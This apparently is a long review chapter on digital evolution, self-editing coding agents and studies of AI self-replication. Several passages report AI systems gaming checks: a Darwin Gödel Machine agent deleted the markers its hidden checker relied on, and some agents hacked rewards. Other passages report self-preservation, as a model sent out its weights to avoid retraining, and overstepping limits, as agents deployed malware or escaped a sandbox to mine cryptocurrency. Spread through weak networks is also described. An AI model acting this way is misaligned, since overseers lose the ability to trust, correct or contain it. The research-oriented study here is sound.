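In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) combined the random start with a reward for useful work. They filled 32 grids with 524,288 random programs in all, each 32 bytes long and written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Each grid had its own polynomial for the programs to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs had a probability of up to 1 of interacting with a partner, compared with 0.3 for one that failed. A program that solved the problem still had to copy itself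 by overwriting its partner with its own code.

The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved problems fell, because these programs had no room for arithmetic. Replicators built around LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later displaced them. An LDIR replicator can work with as few as four bytes, which leaves 28 for calculation.

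LDIR replicators also took over when the researchers removed the problems, though more slowly. They tolerate errors better because a change to one random byte misses their four essential bytes seven times out of eight, which resembles the survival of the flattest. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, the programs evolved a loop that copies one byte at a time. The loop consistently replaced the older method when there were problems to solve, but without problems the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

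To identify the disadvantages of self-copying, Cicala and colleagues compared these programs with ones that the system copied automatically and exactly. They ran each setup 2,000 times, for a million rounds each time.

| Type of problem | Runs that solved it, self-copying programs | Runs that solved it, automatic copying |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

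Most runs solved the linear problems, whether copying was built in or programs had to copy themselves. Programs that had to copy themselves reached their solutions by more varied routes, but this did not make them better at solving the problems. Building the copying in would be the better choice if only the solutions mattered.

Solutions to easier problems helped programs solve harder ones. In the main experiment, about one pairing in 20 drew its partner from the whole population, so solutions could move between grids. When the researchers stopped this exchange, no grid solved anything harder than a linear problem. Assigning all 524,288 programs to a single problem did not help much either. In separate runs for each of the 32 problems, such populations solved at most 15, all among the simplest. The exchange between grids provided the benefit that a human teacher might get by planning a sequence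 of exercises.

### Copying that stops during a test

Selection can produce behaviour that looks like a plan to deceive an examiner. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe a case from Avida in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study tolerance of mutations separately from copying speed, so he set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

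Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. This let them pass the test and still copy themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Copying speeds still rose, but more slowly, because programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting operations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then outbreed its rivals. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the main population and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

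Blind variation and the deletion rule are enough to explain the Avida result. Among the faster mutants, only those that happened to stop copying on the test inputs survived. A planner that understood the test might also stop copying until it was over, but these programs did not need to represent the test, its purpose or what would happen afterwards.

In a more recent example, some Z80 programs evolved to skip copying themselves during most tests. Copying during a test wasted steps because the system discarded the copy, and longer calculations reduced a program's chance of interacting. One of the processor's registers (small storage slots) held the test input, which was nonzero in 15 cases out of 16, but always held zero when the program met a partner. These programs skipped the copying when the register was not zero, which saved 32 to 46 steps. In two that Cicala and colleagues analyzed,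 the same bytes act as a copying instruction or as part of a memory address, depending on where the processor starts reading them.

Behaviour on a familiar test is therefore poor evidence of foresight, but a new test can be more informative. If Ofria had announced different inputs in advance, a planner that understood the announcement could have held back its copying the first time it met them. The Avida programs could adapt only after the new test had deleted many of their relatives. Failure to hold back on a new test would be weaker evidence that a program lacks foresight, since a planner may not notice that it is being tested.

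None of the programs in these experiments models its own future. The original Tierra program comes closest to representing itself, since it measures its own length before copying. But it does not predict what the copy will do or whether there will be room for it. The experiments can therefore show how selection acts on errors and accidental rewriting, but not how Q would change if a program could foresee selection.

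Blind selection cannot prepare for a future change in mutation size. Suppose that both the tall, narrow peak and the low, broad one are occupied, and that in ten generations mutations will grow from a tenth of the narrow peak's width to its full width. Until then, selection favours the tall peak, and the population on the broad peak shrinks about 400-fold relative to the population on the tall one. After the change, the broad-peak population needs roughly 36 generations to regain its original share. A replicator that foresaw the change and could design descendants for either peak would stay on the tall peak while that was advantageous, then move its descendants to the broad one just before the change.

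## Experiments in which language models write the variants

In Tierra and Avida, random errors change a program regardless of its purpose. A language model can read the program before changing it, and an experimenter can tell the model what the change should achieve. Since 2022, several research groups have replaced random errors with language models, while mostly keeping control of which variants survive and when the system copies them. Their experiments are the closest so far to controlled tests of directed variation.

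### Edits instead of errors

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used a model trained on changes programmers made to files on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Given a file and a short message describing a change, the model writes the change.

One experiment compared how often random mutation and a language model could repair a faulty program with a single edit. The program was meant to check whether an odd number of its four inputs were 1s, and it contained between one and five bugs. Random mutation succeeded far less often with each added bug, and never in 100,000 attempts with five bugs. The language model could repair all five. Its success rate fell only with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind from the others.

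A random mutation has to fix every bug in the same step. If it had a 5% chance of fixing each one, its chance of fixing all five would be about one in 3.2 million. The first four bugs were misnamed variables, so a model that recognises the pattern can correct the names together. The model also had the message "Fixed bugs" and a code comment describing the program's purpose, neither of which random mutation can use.

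In the main experiment, the programs built simulated two-dimensional robots out of masses and springs, and a robot's fitness was the distance it travelled. The model only wrote the edits to the programs. A standard algorithm called MAP-Elites sorted the robots into 1,728 classes by height, width and mass, kept the one that travelled farthest in each class, and chose parents at random from the occupied classes.

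These edits were barely directed at walking. Messages such as "Small change to make_walker function" did not specify a faster robot, and the model's original training data contained no such robots. Lehman and colleagues describe the changes they wanted as "undirected yet semantically meaningful". Training on ordinary code made the model's edited programs more likely to run, but it did little to make the model favour designs that walk further.

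That changed when they trained the language model on the edits that MAP-Elites had accepted. More of its edits then produced working programs, and the robots became better and more varied. Past selection had altered the transmission kernel Q, so an evolutionary model with a fixed Q could not describe the whole experiment.

One starting program arranged the masses in a circle. It led to high-scoring robots, but Lehman and colleagues left them out of the next stage. The robots relied on chaotic movements that seemed to suit only flat ground, and preliminary tests suggested that they made poor starting points for other terrain.

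### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The robots could not edit anything, so improving a robot did not make it better at designing robots. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the program edits itself. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

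The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The language model's weights never changed, and all the evolution took place in the code around it. Each cycle had four steps:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
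3. The parent carried out the proposal in its own code, which produced a child.
4. The system tested the child on coding tasks. If the child could still edit code, it joined the archive, however low its score.

The chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

w = [1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + n)]

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is its number of working children. An agent that solved half its tasks and had no children was about ten times as likely to be picked as a childless agent that solved a fifth. Once it had nine working children, the two were about equally likely.

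The agents and o1 therefore jointly controlled variation. Code that the agents could not edit selected the parents, maintained the archive and determined when copying happened.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

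Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the full system's best agent reached 38%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
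| Only the latest working agent reproduces | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| The best agent always reproduces | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |

The second row is the most useful for a theory of self-redesign. The experiment in that row keeps the archive and the choice of parents but stops descendants from inheriting any improvement in editing. Its gap of 11 points from the full system on SWE-bench is therefore a rough estimate of how much inherited design ability adds. The last column gives part of Q directly. Of 80 children, about 41 could still edit code in the full system, compared with 26 when the first agent did all the editing.

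The estimate is rough because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system also used more computing, since a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and a run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000. The 80 children are not independent evidence, because related variants share faults.

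The archive mattered even more than inherited editing ability. Without the archive, the SWE-bench score rose only from 20% to 23%. In the full run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, and a rule that bred only from the current best agent would have passed over both. These two ancestors resemble the bold program in the discussion of Altenberg's theorem, whose offspring are poor on average but whose line eventually wins.

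### A perfect score without a solution

When its working record became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the tool. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 cycles to reduce this fault. The agent's code placed markers in the record whenever a tool ran. A hidden checker searched for these markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool's output.

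Child 114 achieved the maximum score of 2 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The model could still invent results, but it had no markers to imitate, so the checker detected none. Child 96 scored 1.67 through more honest changes in its lineage, which improved the records of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text.

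Selection by score alone would favor child 114. Under Lo and Zhao's wrong-target theorem, further search would only bring the agents closer to what the checker measures.

It is unclear whether any model anticipated the effect on the score. The agents could not see the checking code, and a comment in the edited program describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format. A harmless attempt to tidy up would have earned the same score. However, Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of cheating more often when they did not hide the checking code. That comparison is better evidence of directed variation than child 114, because the two conditions differ in what the model knows about the test.

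### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score on coding tasks as a sign that an agent will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the score is a weak guide. Their system judges an agent by its *clade*, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The estimate is simple:

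estimated value of an agent = tests passed by its clade / tests taken by its clade

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 50 tests and its descendants passed 20 of 100, while agent B passed 20 of 50 and its descendants passed 60 of 100. A's own score is higher, 60% against 40%. But A's clade (A and its descendants) passed 33% of its tests and B's passed 53%, so the system is more likely to breed from B. The system also adds some randomness, with more for clades that have taken few tests, so that a few unlucky results don't rule an agent out.

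Wang and colleagues checked the estimate on finished trees of agents by comparing each agent's estimated value with the best average score among its descendants. They left the branch containing that best descendant out of the estimate, which would otherwise be based partly on the score it was meant to predict. The table gives the correlations, weighted by the number of tests behind each estimate. SICA is a related system that builds on its best-scoring agent.

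| System | What it uses to judge a parent | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade's score | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Squaring these figures shows that an agent's own score accounts for 8–20% of the variation and the clade's for 39–61%. Without the weighting, the clade's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406. The clade estimate adds nothing until an agent has descendants, because until then it equals the agent's own score.

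The effect on the final agents was modest. Starting from 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the newer system, used less than half the processor time, and a longer run on all 500 tasks raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues want to estimate the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the budget runs out. Like Harris's lineage exponent, this quantity measures a program by what its descendants will become. As with the exponent, no descendant can have a higher value than its ancestor, provided that the final choice picks the truly best agent. Their estimate lacks this property because it is an average, and a good branch can have a higher average than the whole clade.

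The two measures can rank programs differently. Suppose a program has a fitness of 10, but only a tenth of its offspring inherit its design and the rest have a fitness of zero. Its lineage exponent is 1, so a program with a fitness of 2 that copies itself perfectly will outgrow it. But the first program wins by 10 to 2 if each is scored by the fitness of the best agent in its clade. That ranking is right for an engineer with an archive, who can store a good agent after finding it once. In a population without an archive, a good design has to survive repeated copying.

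### Programs that fight each other

The coding agents all faced fixed tests, so one agent's success did not change another's score. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead had programs compete against each other in Core War, the game that inspired VENUS. In each round, their system evolves a program, called a warrior, to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writes and edits the warriors. The model is told to make changes that could improve performance, but its instructions do not include the results of any battle.

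The system again uses MAP-Elites to select warriors. Some warriors copy themselves during a battle, but those copies play no part in evolution, because only the system selects which warriors the model edits next.

In a battle between two warriors, the system distributes two units of fitness evenly over time, splitting them among the warriors still alive. If one warrior dies halfway through, it receives 0.5 and its opponent receives 1.5. A warrior's fitness depends on its opponents, as a parasite's does in Tierra.

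Without selection, a warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt defeated, on average, 1.7% of the human-designed warriors. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate opponent for each of 294 human warriors. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a typical evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them.

Warriors became more versatile when they had to face a series of past champions. In 96 runs with different starting warriors, later champions did better against human-written warriors they had never faced. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in behavior, but not in code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which different species evolve similar traits. But the same language model wrote the edits in every run, and guided variation also makes separate populations alike. Letting the model make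 as many edits while the system keeps warriors at random could help tell these explanations apart.

When variants faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest, rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%. In the earlier example of legal and medical programs, forecasting stopped the population from switching back and forth. Here a record of past opponents, which the experimenters supplied, had a similar effect.

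They also found that a simple statistical model could predict 46% of the variation in warriors' success against human opponents from the code alone. A designer could therefore discard some poor variants before testing them in battle. According to *RSI-Anything* (October 2026), its system for self-improving agents similarly uses predictions to guide which candidate changes it selects. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents does not use prediction in this way.

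### A research agent that rewrites a research agent

AIDE² applies the same approach to agents that do AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an outer agent rewrote the code of an inner agent, which then worked on research tasks with a fixed budget. The inner agent saw one set of scores while it worked, but the system graded it on separate, hidden data and kept a rewrite only if the grade beat the best so far.

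In an eight-day run, the system kept seven of 99 rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of cumulative improvement. If all 100 grades had been independent draws from the same distribution, about four of the 99 later ones would have set a new record by chance. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. More convincing evidence comes from four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, that played no part in selection. On these, the final agent outperformed the first one and matched or beat the human-built one.

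The run was also less self-referential than its name suggests. The human-built agent did all the rewriting, so improvements to the inner agent did not make the next rewrite any better. This is similar to the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent does all the editing. Srikanth and colleagues also tried an evolved agent in the outer role. It produced further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at rewriting than the human-built agent, and more runs were too expensive.

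Some newer designs make more of the process modifiable. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the agent that writes the improvements can itself be edited and evolves together with the agent that does the tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it is working. Such an agent has no separate parent and child, so a theorist would have to decide where one generation ends and the next begins.

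### Drift towards and away from cheating

Selection made the AIDE² agents less likely to cheat, although nobody had asked for this. Their rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% on a type of programming task that the system had not used for selection. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. The hidden grades plausibly explain the drop, because an agent that inflated the scores it could see gained nothing when the system graded its work on other data.

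*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports drift in the opposite direction. In its experiments, language-model agents at first kept to the constraints from their training but abandoned them as they adapted to experience. Individual agents drifted when they repeatedly received high rewards for breaking a rule, and rule-breaking also spread from agent to agent by imitation. Current reinforcement-learning alignment methods gave only limited protection.

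If imitators count as descendants, as in the models of human culture, an individual agent's drift falls under the transmission term of the Price equation, and imitation falls under the selection term if successful rule-breakers attract more imitators. The agents controlled their own behaviour, while the experimenters built the environments that rewarded it. The results therefore support the claim that alignment can erode when breaking rules brings rewards, but they don't show how often rule-breaking is rewarded outside the laboratory.

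Both results are consistent with behaviour moving towards whatever the process rewarded. Researchers could test this directly by running AIDE² twice from the same starting agent, selecting on hidden grades in one run and on visible scores in the other.

### How well AI chooses what to try

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the quality of a model's ideas from its skill at carrying them out, which none of the experiments above does. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. There were eight AI research tasks, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

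Efficiency here compares how much computing a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

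In this test, the model produces the variants and also decides which result to build on and which submission to enter. The experimenters only score the submission. But the model does not alter or copy itself, and the tasks were deliberately easy to check. The figure of 2.3 compares AI with a human expert at choosing experiments, not with random search, so it does not measure how far either is from blind variation.

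### Fitting an evolutionary equation

None of these studies fits the Price equation or the selection-mutation model to its results. Kumar and colleagues fit trend lines, as do Jaffe and Sherburn, while Wang and colleagues calculate correlations. Lo and Zhao cite both the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², but they derive their rates of adaptation from theory, not from either system's records.

Dividing past changes into selection and transmission would be fairly easy, because the Darwin Gödel Machine already records each agent's parent and score. Agents never leave the archive, so each one counts as leaving an exact copy of itself as well as any children. Suppose the archive holds agents that score 20%, 30% and 40%, and the best one has two children that score 34% and 50%. The archive's mean rises from 30% to 34.8%. Selection contributes 4 points, because the best agent has three of the five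 descendants (its copy and two children), and transmission contributes 0.8 points, because the children score an average of 2 points higher than their parent.

Test noise could distort this division. With 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. A system that breeds from high scorers will often pick agents that were merely lucky, and their children will tend to score lower even if every edit was harmless. The measured gain from selection would be too high, and the transmission term too low by the same amount. Retesting the chosen parents on fresh tasks would remove this bias.

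A forecast requires Q, and one run produces too few children per parent to estimate it. If a parent has a 10% chance of producing a better child, measuring that chance to within about three percentage points takes about 100 children. Zhang and colleagues report a cost of $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, so testing 100 children of one parent would cost $35,000. The same number of tests would cost about $500 on Polyglot, where they used a cheaper model. The log would also have to include the children that could not edit code, since these were nearly half of the total and the archive leaves them out.

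Q may depend on what the model is given as well as on the parent. The outer agent in AIDE² reads earlier agents and their grades before it proposes a rewrite, so the same parent could have different children later in the run. Researchers would therefore need to save the instructions, the earlier results and any other input to the model. They could also vary some of these inputs deliberately. In *ELMER*, for example, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model to make small, medium or large changes on request, and compared how much of the parent's fitness was kept with how much the program's behaviour changed. A test of direction could instead vary the stated aim, as in the experiment with fast and memory-saving programs proposed earlier.

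To measure foresight, researchers would have to record the language model's forecast for each variant before testing it. If the forecasts predicted which variants would do better, they would show that the model had useful knowledge of the consequences of its changes. Comparing its variants with random changes to the same parent would show how much that knowledge improved them. The estimate of Q would apply only to the model that wrote the variants, and it could soon be out of date if efficiency at choosing experiments keeps doubling every three months.

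## AI systems that copy themselves, and whether humans still do the selecting

When language models wrote the variants in laboratory experiments, the researchers' own code made the copies. Other researchers have tested whether an AI system can do the copying too. Public discussion of their results often runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- An AI system can copy itself when someone tells it to.
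- An AI system chooses to copy itself when nobody has told it to.
- Inherited differences between copies affect how many descendants they leave.

A system can copy itself, make choices, or have some versions that spread better than others, and each of these can be true without the others. Old computer viruses copied themselves without choosing anything, and some versions of a chain letter spread better than others even though people do all the copying.

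### Copying on instruction

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills that self-copying would require. None of the seven leading models that AISI tested had all of these skills. The best ones were consistently good at tasks such as using the websites of cloud-computing providers, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to those machines. In one task, an agent had to place copies of itself across a network, and AISI then checked whether a copy could do the same. AISI cautioned that a model might pass the test for every skill and still fail to combine them.

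Tests of the whole process have mostly used easy conditions. *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews an early claim of success. The system had copied a running instance of itself to another filesystem in roughly 30 steps, most of which language models could already do well. The researchers ran few trials, but the reviewer credited the system with changing its approach when it met errors.

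Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, set a harder test in 2026, in which models had to copy themselves to another computer on a controlled network. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the researchers instructed the models to do this, and some transferred both their weights and the software that runs them. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed to the rise in success on the whole process within 12 months, from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. But the researchers had deliberately put weaknesses in the network, and the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such environments to "soft jelly".

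In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested parts of the self-replication process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also spread a 26-billion-parameter model over 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, where it produced 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds.

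In the third test, an agent had to spread through a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large model that anyone can download, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other downloadable model in the test could complete the sequence by itself. The machines accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat these results as an upper bound on success in the real world.

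GLM-5.2 did not install itself, however. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitation devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each machine. A replicator has to pass on its own differences, but none of GLM-5.2's weights reached the eight machines. Switching off that one server would also have stopped the spread, whereas Zhou and Freeman describe the danger of a replicator with no central point to switch off.

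According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Kurtzer is right that the network test showed no self-replication, if the term means a model copying its own weights. Palisade's models did copy their own weights, but they were instructed to. Zhou and Freeman also concede, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

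Zhou and Freeman's warning is about the near future. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the steps but make mistakes when they combine them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The estimate relies on an index of general ability, and a model could score well on it without being reliable over a long sequence of steps.

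Size is the main obstacle for now. Saxton tried a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls the lights at home. It passed six of eight checks, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its device list. The next larger version needed more memory than the computer had free. The test lasted one evening and used six prompts, but it illustrates the gap between models that fit on cheap devices and models that can be trusted with a long task.

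Copying on such devices would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference at the speed of the TV boxes. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years in total, even at the fastest speed. The copies would share that work. If every copy produced another every 28 hours, a population would pass two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Real spread would be slower because attempts fail and owners clean or unplug their devices.

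### Notes for the next generation

Anthropic's most relevant result for evolutionary theory concerns inheritance. When instances of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, failed to set up inference, they wrote notes on what had gone wrong, and their successors read them. The technology site Digital Trends reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The Czech account *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (Centrum.cz) gives the later figure as 61–84%. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), in *Anthropic惊人预警*, describes 84% as the highest value, so it may not be typical.

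All the instances had the same weights, so the notes were the only obvious reason for later ones to do better. Access to a far more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help in the same way. According to Wallstreetcn, the small models often did not know what to ask it.

This is guided variation applied to notes instead of fishing hooks. Suppose the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and the notes could eventually have raised that to 100%. Each handover would have to close about 27% of the remaining gap to reach 84% in the fifth generation, or about 8% to reach 61%. Lo and Zhao assume 10% in their main example, though their gap is in a program's behaviour, not its success rate. The figures from Anthropic's test are too rough to support a forecast, but researchers could estimate a learning rate from real agents in this way.

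The test provides evidence of inheritance but not of selection, because instances that failed also passed notes to successors. If every instance has exactly one successor, the selection term of the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for all of the improvement.

Outside the laboratory, a higher success rate could mean more descendants. Suppose each copy tries to install one new copy per round. The table gives the factor by which the population would multiply per round in two cases: if nobody removes any copies, and if owners remove 60% of the existing copies after each round.

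| Success rate | Growth per round, no removals | Growth per round, 60% of older copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| 61% | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| 84% | 1.84 | 1.24 |

With removals, a population at the lowest success rate would shrink to a fifth of its size in ten rounds, while one at the highest rate would grow almost ninefold. Useful notes could therefore determine whether a lineage survives, but advice about one kind of device may be worthless or misleading on another.

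### Copying without instruction

Models have occasionally copied themselves in tests without being told to. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*, described a few cases in which the model took fictional opportunities to send its weights to outside servers. The model generally did this only when it was about to be retrained in a way that was clearly extremely harmful and conflicted with its values, and when the recipient was a human-run service set up to handle such situations safely. Anthropic was not acutely concerned, because the behaviour appeared only in exceptional circumstances.

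Copying made sense in these stories because of what retraining would later do to the model, so the behaviour looks like foresight. Alternatively, the model might have learned in training to act out a familiar plot about an AI that escapes. A few cases in invented settings can't settle which explanation is right, or how often a model would copy itself if the servers were real.

A later experiment used a task closer to ordinary work. In August 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic gave three instances of one Claude model conflicting objectives for moving a shared program into a different programming language. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already observed in real deployments. The agents used the malware's self-copying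 to try to win a dispute, and did not copy themselves.

Other incidents involve only part of what a self-copying agent would need. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's agents left notes for one another during the Hugging Face incident. Such notes pass on what an agent has learned but do not create a new agent. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. It acquired resources but did not use them to copy itself.

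### Agents made of text

An agent might spread without copying any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), another LessWrong post, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a framework that helps a language model carry out long-running tasks. Small text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, define such an agent. GLM-5.2 takes up about 20 million times as much space. The files do nothing until a language model reads them, but many agents can use the same model, so the files distinguish one agent from another.

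The post argues that these agents would combine selection with intelligent redesign. Files would become more common if their agents arranged for more copies, and an agent could also rewrite its files before passing them on. Fifty kilobytes of English is roughly 8,000 words, which a language model can read and revise in one session, but no model can yet read billions of its own weights and identify which ones to change.

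The files carry only part of what a text agent inherits, because its behavior also depends on the underlying model. If the company that supplies the model updates it, every agent that relies on it may behave differently, even though no file has changed. The company could also cut off the agents' access. A lineage of text agents would therefore do better if its files worked with several models, much as a parasite gains from having several hosts.

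The post is a forecast, and there are few working examples. It describes Moltbunker, a project for hosting such agents, as probably a cryptocurrency scam that will never operate, but says a working project of the same kind could plausibly appear within a year.

### Do inherited differences decide which copies spread?

To show selection among AI copies, researchers would have to find inherited differences between the copies and show that those differences affect how many descendants each copy leaves. No study of self-copying models has done this. Palisade and AISI measured whether copying succeeded, and Anthropic's notes changed what successors could do.

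The nearest evidence comes from laboratory systems that keep and discard prompts, skills and memories, and it suggests that selection can be weak. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) examined seven such methods with six models, using more than 10 million language model calls. Helpful candidates existed, but selection was no better than random at telling them from harmful ones, so errors built up over successive rounds. The performance gaps between published methods were also typically smaller than the gap between two runs of the same method.

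Noise in test scores can leave inherited differences with little influence on what survives, even if the developer always keeps the higher scorer. Suppose that a new set of notes raises an AI system's true success rate from 50% to 52%, and that a developer compares it with the old set on 60 tasks each. The better notes will score higher only about 59% of the time, while a coin toss would pick them 50% of the time.

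Ren's finding applies to evaluation on small sets of tasks. Much of this luck would average out in a population of millions of agents, so selection could act on small differences. It would favor whatever made files spread, which might have little to do with their usefulness.

### Competition and domestication

Companies and their customers largely decide which of today's AI systems get copied. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this gives people less control than it seems to. AI systems vary, developers carry the features of successful versions over to new ones, and some versions spread more than others. By his account, this already meets the basic conditions for natural selection, and competition limits what companies and customers can choose.

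Suppose one company sells a cautious agent, and a rival's agent gets 10% more work done by ignoring inconvenient rules. If customers pay for finished work, the first company has to do the same or lose business, although the staff of both might prefer cautious agents. Hendrycks expects this sort of pressure to lead companies and armed forces to produce agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

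The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but deny that selfish machines follow from it. Their argument uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Each population has a position in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, including:

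- how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits
- whether small changes in a trait make only small differences to fitness
- whether reproductive success depends on an individual's own features or on outside circumstances

Textbook examples of evolution score high on all of these dimensions, and in such populations selection can build complicated adaptations step by step. If lightning alone determined which animals in a herd had young, the herd would score near zero on the last dimension, because survival would not depend on the animals' traits.

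AI systems fit some conditions for Darwinian evolution better than others. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so AI has more faithful inheritance than most organisms. But one redesign can change a program drastically, and a program may spread mainly because its maker has a large advertising budget. Developers also direct how AI changes, which makes it less Darwinian still, and Boudry and Friederich therefore compare the process to domestication. Breeders can select for docility, obedience and lack of aggression. Even a ruthlessly competitive market might therefore favour tame machines if customers want them.

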